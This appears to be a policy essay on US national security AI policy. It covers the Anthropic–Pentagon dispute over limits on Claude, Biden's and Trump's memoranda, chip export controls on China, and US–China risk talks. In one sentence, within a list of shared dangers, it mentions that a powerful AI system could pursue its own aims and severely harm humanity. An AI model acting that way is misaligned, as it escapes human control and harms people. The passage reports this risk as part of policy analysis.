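Anthropic argued that today's leading systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. According to SecurityWeek, Emil Michael, the under secretary who spoke for the Pentagon, complained that the company also wanted to stop the department from collecting public information about people in bulk. Anthropic disputed parts of his account and described the protections it wanted as narrow. Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to the Pentagon's terms, though some still had to prepare their systems for classified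 work.

Biden's framework was in force throughout the dispute but could not resolve it. It left autonomous weapons to an existing Pentagon directive. On surveillance, it banned tracking people solely because they had exercised rights such as free speech, but not analyzing large amounts of lawfully collected data about Americans. Both sides could therefore agree that the Pentagon must obey the law and still disagree about what Claude should do.

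Two federal courts have since issued opposite rulings on separate legal grounds. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that a judge in California found over the summer that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion 2–1 under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary.

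On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute gives some support to Sullivan's claim about uncertainty, because the Pentagon lost a leading model it was already using for lack of agreed rules. But the uncertainty was about who decides what a model may do, and safety testing would not have removed it. The Pentagon saw the company's own safeguards as the source of the uncertainty.

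### Trump's replacement

Trump replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, three months after the Pentagon began removing Claude. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates." In NSPM-11, Trump blamed earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption and for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors."

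He gave no figures on delay, so the claim that safeguards slowed agencies down is no better supported than Sullivan's claim that they would speed agencies up. The charge about vendors does not match the text of NSM-25, in which Biden asked for a wide range of AI systems and a competitive market. It is a fairer description of the Pentagon in early 2026, because some of Anthropic's competitors were not yet ready for classified work.

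Commentators disagree about how much changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen and published by the Council on Foreign Relations, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz sees more continuity than change. Horowitz's view is more accurate on speed and human responsibility, but the differences on testing, written safeguards and vendors are large.

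Both Presidents wanted the newest models in use quickly. Biden allowed 210 days for recommendations, which others would then consider. Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to update their own purchasing so that staff could use models as advanced as those available to the public.

**Testing.** Trump's NSPM-11 gives no role to the former AI Safety Institute, which can continue its voluntary tests under other policies. Its public text does not order tests of models for biological, chemical or nuclear dangers. NSPM-11 concentrates on the systems agencies themselves use, and the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence are to write standard methods for testing them. This could improve testing for military work, but it does less to find out what a model sold to the public might help a terrorist do.

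**Safeguards.** Trump also rescinded NSM-25's "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework with its bans and minimum safeguards. NSPM-11 has broader prohibitions against censoring speech, building in ideological bias and conducting unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that agencies now had little guidance on how to protect rights. It also criticized a reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the country have constitutional rights too.

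EPIC is right about the text, but Trump also ordered a new governance policy by 3 September, which is to be as consistent with the rules for civilian agencies as is appropriate. His administration issued those rules in 2025, and they include minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. How much protection was lost therefore depends on how closely the new policy follows the civilian rules.

Biden wanted military AI to operate within a responsible human chain of command, and Trump's NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable at every level. Horowitz approves of human accountability and notes that experts from both parties have argued for it for years. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out, because it has shown little respect for limits on its power. Biden's framework also gave civil liberties officers a role in oversight and required annual reports on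 their work. NSPM-11 does neither, and its public text does not repeat the ban on taking humans out of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump's rules for AI vendors go well beyond Biden's. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. A commander has good reason to want software that its maker can't switch off in the middle of an operation. But the same rule could delay a company's urgent fix for a dangerous fault, and the threat of losing contracts may discourage suppliers from raising objections.

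The memorandum has also met opposition in Congress, where Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

### Who should set the limits

Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote the other half of the Council on Foreign Relations piece. He argues that NSPM-11 establishes the government's control over the AI systems it buys but leaves open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what those systems may lawfully do. He wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised rules on autonomous weapons into law.

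Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* also favors elected institutions over companies, but would keep some technical limits inside the models as a backup. That is a reasonable compromise if the Pentagon knows about the limits when it signs the contract. It would not have ended the 2026 dispute, though, because the Pentagon knew what the limits were and rejected them.

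Six months before the dispute, Sullivan had suggested a way to agree on rules. In the August 2025 interview, he said it was too early to be very prescriptive because nobody knew where the technology was going. He wanted the government to prepare rules and standards that Congress or the executive branch could bring into force when needed, and to decide when to do so through "careful dialogue between Washington and Silicon Valley and the rest of the country."

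Sullivan was talking about AI policy in general, and his advice suits problems that develop slowly. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days, so rules like those Sullivan described would have helped only if Congress had already passed them.

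## Keeping a lead over China and managing the shared dangers

Sullivan wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly because he expected rivals to use it against the United States, and China worried him most. In the speech, he warned of "strategic surprise", the military term for an attack or new capability that a government fails to foresee. He also worried about countries building their economies on Chinese digital infrastructure. He said this infrastructure would not protect sensitive data, could help governments watch and censor people, and could leave countries open to coercion.

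In August 2025 Labenz asked Sullivan on The Cognitive Revolution what an American from the Midwest should fear from China, and Sullivan gave four examples. China subsidizes strategic industries and then floods the world with cheap goods, which ruins competitors elsewhere. It punishes speech abroad, as in 2019, when the NBA largely gave in to Beijing's anger after the general manager of the Houston Rockets supported protesters in Hong Kong. Chinese hackers have planted malware in American infrastructure in a campaign called Volt Typhoon. And China has carried out what is probably the largest peacetime military buildup in history.

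A lead in AI would help with some of these problems more than others. Better models could find malware and strengthen the armed forces, but they would do little about subsidized exports. Sullivan feared that if the whole world ran on Chinese AI, Beijing could penalize people anywhere for what they said. All four examples are good reasons not to fall behind, but they don't show that the United States needs a large lead. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) argues that the country only has to avoid becoming a clear laggard. Sullivan wants more than that because he thinks very powerful AI would transform military and intelligence work, and he would not share it with a competitor, just as he would not share a new jet engine.

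In the speech, Sullivan proposed to keep the American lead through talent, chips, power and research funding. He said the country would need tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of new clean power within a few years, and noted that China's science budget was growing by 10 percent a year while American funding for nondefense research had fallen. He has said the most about chips, the only one of the four that Washington can also withhold from China.

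### Small yard, high fence

In October 2022, the Biden administration stopped sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Sullivan described the policy as a "small yard, high fence". In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), an interview with Bob Davis, he said the yard contains only a few technologies with serious national security uses, and the fence is a strict limit on exporting them. China could still buy chips for games and ordinary electronics.

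A month before the 2022 controls, Sullivan had said that the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in certain technologies, which sounds much broader than a "small yard" of restrictions. He told Davis that the two ideas fit together, because the controls covered few products but were meant to keep China more than one generation behind in them. His explanation fits the range of products but is less convincing about the effects, since nearly every use of AI needs compute, and a ban on a few chips can hold back a whole economy.

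Sullivan told Jordan Schneider on the podcast ChinaTalk in 2025 that his team kept the yard small after considering how China might retaliate, what allies and companies would accept, and where national security ended and ordinary commerce began. China answered the chip controls by limiting exports of the metals gallium and germanium, a response he considered manageable. When Trump imposed tariffs of 145 percent in 2025, China cut off rare earths, which American industry needs for magnets, and Trump backed down. Sullivan sees this as support for his more careful approach. He also admits that his administration knew about the rare earth problem and did not move fast enough to fix it.

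Sullivan concedes mistakes in the export controls. The 2022 rule restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with each other, so Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell China a version with slower connections until the administration rewrote the rule. Chinese companies also stockpiled chipmaking equipment while the administration negotiated with the allies that produce it. The administration could instead have claimed legal control over foreign machines containing American technology, and Sullivan is still not sure that negotiating was the right choice.

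### Objections to the controls

Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls only push China to build its own chip industry sooner. In *The Tech High Ground*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sullivan (2026) replies that Chinese leaders had made this a top priority and spent heavily on it before anyone in Washington considered the controls. That is true, but subsidies don't make companies want to buy the chips. The controls gave Chinese AI companies a reason to buy domestic chips that they might otherwise have rejected.

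*Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, gives estimates that allow a rough test. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can use, including chips they rent abroad. The table shows how many times larger the American total would be in 2030.

| Policy in Washington | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
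|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If the controls have no effect on Chinese production, they widen the American lead in either column. If Huang is entirely right, and strict controls cause fast growth while looser ones prevent it, both policies lead to a fivefold gap in 2030, so the controls have gained nothing by then. They would still have helped earlier, because Rhodium expects a twelvefold gap in 2027 under strict enforcement, against sevenfold under the looser policy. People who expect superintelligence before 2030 would probably accept that trade-off, but those who expect decades of competition have more reason to worry about a China that no longer needs American chips.

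Labenz raised the possibility that China's leaders might reason as Japan's did in 1941, when the United States cut off Japan's oil and they decided to attack while they still could, if compute is now as important as oil was then. Sullivan answered that he had seen no evidence of this, that the controls cover only the highest-end chips and tools, and that nobody expects the United States to go to war over China's own export controls. He added that people who make this comparison often say the controls don't work.

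His last point is weaker than the others. The controls could work for several years and then fail, as Labenz himself suspected, and China would be under the most pressure during those years. But the comparison with Japan has a bigger flaw, because China's economy and armed forces can run without the newest AI chips, while a navy cannot sail without oil. That could change if one country came close to superintelligence, and Sullivan's answer would then be weaker.

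Labenz also asked whether the controls would deny ordinary Chinese people an AI doctor. He had noticed that defenders of the controls used to talk about weapons and now talked about having ten times as many AI workers as China. Sullivan said that denying people medical care was neither the aim nor a likely result. He acknowledged that hospitals and armies use the same chips, but Chinese technology companies have close ties to the military, and he saw no way to ensure that chips sold for one purpose would be used only for that purpose.

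Chinese companies already offer capable models at low prices, so few patients would go without AI altogether. Supplying enough of it is harder, because serving more than a billion people takes a great many chips. If the controls leave China with a fraction of America's compute, some useful services there will be slower, scarcer or more expensive. Sullivan can argue that the controls justify this harm, but he can't deny that they cause it.

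### Selling chips to the rest of the world

Sullivan called his approach to other countries "protect and promote", which meant keeping the most advanced technology away from rivals while helping everyone else adopt American AI. The rule he previewed in the speech came out in January 2025 as the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into tiers, with few limits for close allies, caps on chips for most others, and continued restrictions on China and other countries under US arms embargoes. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says the rule let approved companies build data centers in certain places without seeking permission each time. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, starting with those that took at least 10^26 operations to train.

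In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, complained that it had restricted the global spread of American technology, according to CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025). Sacks had a point, because a country that reaches its limit on American chips has a reason to consider Chinese ones, which Sullivan wanted to prevent. But the administration had no replacement ready.

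The same month, Trump announced large data center deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Sullivan was open to selling them chips. He told Labenz that he wanted the world to run on American AI and had himself encouraged partnerships with the Emirates. His conditions were strict security, to keep chips from reaching China, and a limit on the number of chips, so that the United States did not come to depend on the Gulf for compute as it once had for oil. He wanted most American computing capacity, and all the leading training runs, to stay in the United States. When Labenz objected that these governments do not share American values, Sullivan said that values should be part of the discussion but that he would not blacklist the two countries.

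He was much more critical of sales to China. In August 2025 he said that Trump's AI Action Plan promised to keep powerful chips from China while the administration was letting Nvidia sell it the H20 chip. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security went further in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that it would refuse licenses for the more powerful H200 and similar chips. Under the rule, sellers may ship to China and Macau at most half as many of a given chip as they ship to customers in the United States, and buyers must screen out unauthorized remote users.

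Sullivan told The Wire China that the H200 chip should be among the technologies the United States restricts. He said China's biggest obstacle at the AI frontier is a shortage of compute, and added, "We're essentially solving China's problem for it." The cap on exports to China limits the damage, but it rises whenever U.S. sales do.

Chinese companies could also get compute by renting American chips in data centers outside China. In May guidance, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that chips for Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed a license, but a company can rent chips without owning any. The administration closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies based in China.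 The threshold for "significant" is roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licenses for most sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, which had gone unenforced for 18 months.

The policy may not be settled. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, although BIS is part of the Commerce Department. Commerce had resisted the rule for some time and will enforce it, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting. Asked about the two cabinet secretaries involved, Trump said that one wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blow-up", and that he understood both sides.

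### A contest with no finish line

Sullivan ended the 2024 speech by promising that "we will win the competition for the 21st century." In *The Tech High Ground*, published in the May/June 2026 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, he drops the idea of a final victory, writing that the contest has no end date and that beating China is not the point if Americans do not become safer and better off.

He had also changed his mind about what the two countries were competing in. For decades, he argues, Americans assumed that if they invented things first, wealth and power would follow. China concentrated on making things in huge quantities and controlling the materials that others need. It now makes more than 70 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries, and its dominance in production has helped it pull ahead in battery research. When factories move abroad, engineers' practical knowledge goes with them.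 Sullivan therefore wants the US government to use loan guarantees, price floors and its own purchases to bring some production back, and to coordinate with allies on the rest.

He gives adoption equal weight, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's work on how inventions raise productivity only once they spread through an economy. He had made this argument about soldiers and spies in the speech, and in the essay he extends it to factories and to other countries' cloud services and technical standards.

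This describes batteries better than it describes AI in every possible future. In his essay with Feldman a few months earlier, Sullivan had acknowledged that superintelligence might arrive and be hard to copy. The first country to build it might then gain a lead that the other could never close, which would in effect be a finish line. Rhodium considers whether this would happen to be the central question about AI that builds its own successors. *The Tech High Ground* makes most sense if the answer is no, and Sullivan does not say how much of its advice would still apply if the answer were yes.

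### How large the lead is

At a Harvard forum on 5 October 2026, Sullivan estimated the American lead in frontier AI at about six months and credited most of it to chips. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said China makes only about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40 percent. Ylli Bajraktari, who heads a think tank on technological competition and spoke alongside him, agreed that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

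If the 40 percent is a share of Nvidia's output, the United States has an advantage of about 2.5 times. Rhodium's estimates suggest an advantage of six or seven times around 2027, even without strict enforcement. The figures probably differ partly because Sullivan compared China's supply with one company's output, while Rhodium compared all the compute available to each side, and the United States has been accumulating compute for longer.

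Sullivan's own numbers imply that China gets about nine-tenths of its effective supply by going around the controls, so they were not hard to evade. This weakens his earlier claims in The Wire China's interview that the difference in compute was "night and day" and that the controls were working. Trump's decisions explain only part of the leak. In 2024, when Sullivan was still in office, American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Sullivan's numbers do support closing the gaps, and Rhodium agrees that strict enforcement would roughly double the American advantage in 2027.

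The six-month lead is harder to check, because it depends on which abilities one compares and whether one counts unreleased models. It also depends on more than chips, since Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation. In July 2026 Anthropic said that rivals were using distillation without permission and rapidly closing the gap, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Limits on distillation and tighter access to Nvidia chips could widen the gap again through 2027, according to a CNBC report cited by Tao (2026) in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in China's state-run Global Times.

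### Managed competition

Sullivan has always expected the United States to need diplomacy with China even if it holds a lead. He calls his policy "managed competition", in which the two countries compete as hard as they can while their leaders, diplomats and military officers talk often enough to prevent a war. He told Labenz that the United States should not aim to change China's government. He also doubts that any grand bargain could end the rivalry, which he described as a "chronic condition" that both sides have to live with.

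In his January 2026 essay *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan listed dangers that threaten both countries. Terrorists could use AI to design new biological weapons or attack power grids. Military systems that act too quickly could start a conflict nobody wanted, and automated trading could crash markets. A powerful AI system could also pursue its own aims and severely harm humanity.

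American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Sullivan admits that the meeting produced no significant results, though the two sides identified areas for further work. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping stated in Peru that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The sentence took a year to negotiate, even though hardly anyone would disagree with it. Sullivan says it took so long because Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so China had to break with Moscow to agree.

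Harder agreements would need a way to check that both sides were keeping them. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell what a model can do, and the same model may help both a scientist and a weapons designer. Sullivan also points out that private companies do most of the American work, so governments can't settle the matter alone. He wants regular talks between senior officials anyway, because nuclear arms control took years to build and AI is developing much faster.

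Trump and Xi have since gone further in some ways. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. This would cover far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but Voice of America (November 2026) did not find it in any written statement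 from the talks.

None of this would slow the development of AI. At the October forum, Sullivan said he did not think China was ready for an agreement on "pacing the frontier", meaning a deliberate limit on how fast the most advanced systems improve, but he expected the two countries to need some kind of deal eventually. He said the most important race might be to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each side is so intent on winning that neither takes the steps needed for safety.

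### Whether a lead leaves room for restraint

Critics of the race would say Sullivan's own policy helps cause the danger he describes. Labenz put the argument to him directly. If each country believes the other wants a dominant position, neither will risk slowing down, and a promise to do so is hard to trust because satellites can photograph missile silos but cannot show what is happening inside a data center. On this view, talks about safety will fail as long as Washington says it intends to stay ahead.

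Sullivan admitted that his answer would sound evasive. He thinks it is too early to declare for or against dominance, and that some ambiguity is safer than a firm statement either way. For now he wants to keep the lead, ensure no other country's AI could leave the United States helpless, and keep talking to avoid accidents. In *The Tech High Ground* he adds that greater technological strength gives Washington more leverage to get agreements on risk.

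If China adopts the same aims, both countries can try to avoid being helpless, and could even help each other do it, but they cannot both be ahead. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons shows that a tough chip policy need not end cooperation, but neither side gave up anything it wanted. Sullivan has not said what the United States would use its leverage to offer. If China demanded access to chips in return for slowing down, he would have to choose between the chip restrictions and the agreement.

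The best reply to the critics is that only a country with a lead can wait without falling behind. Rhodium reports a version of this argument from people who think self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits and therefore want tighter controls to slow China at the same time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei suggested a pause of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Sullivan is right about the six-month lead, and China used every day of each pause to catch up, the United States could pause two or three times before it needed China to wait as well.
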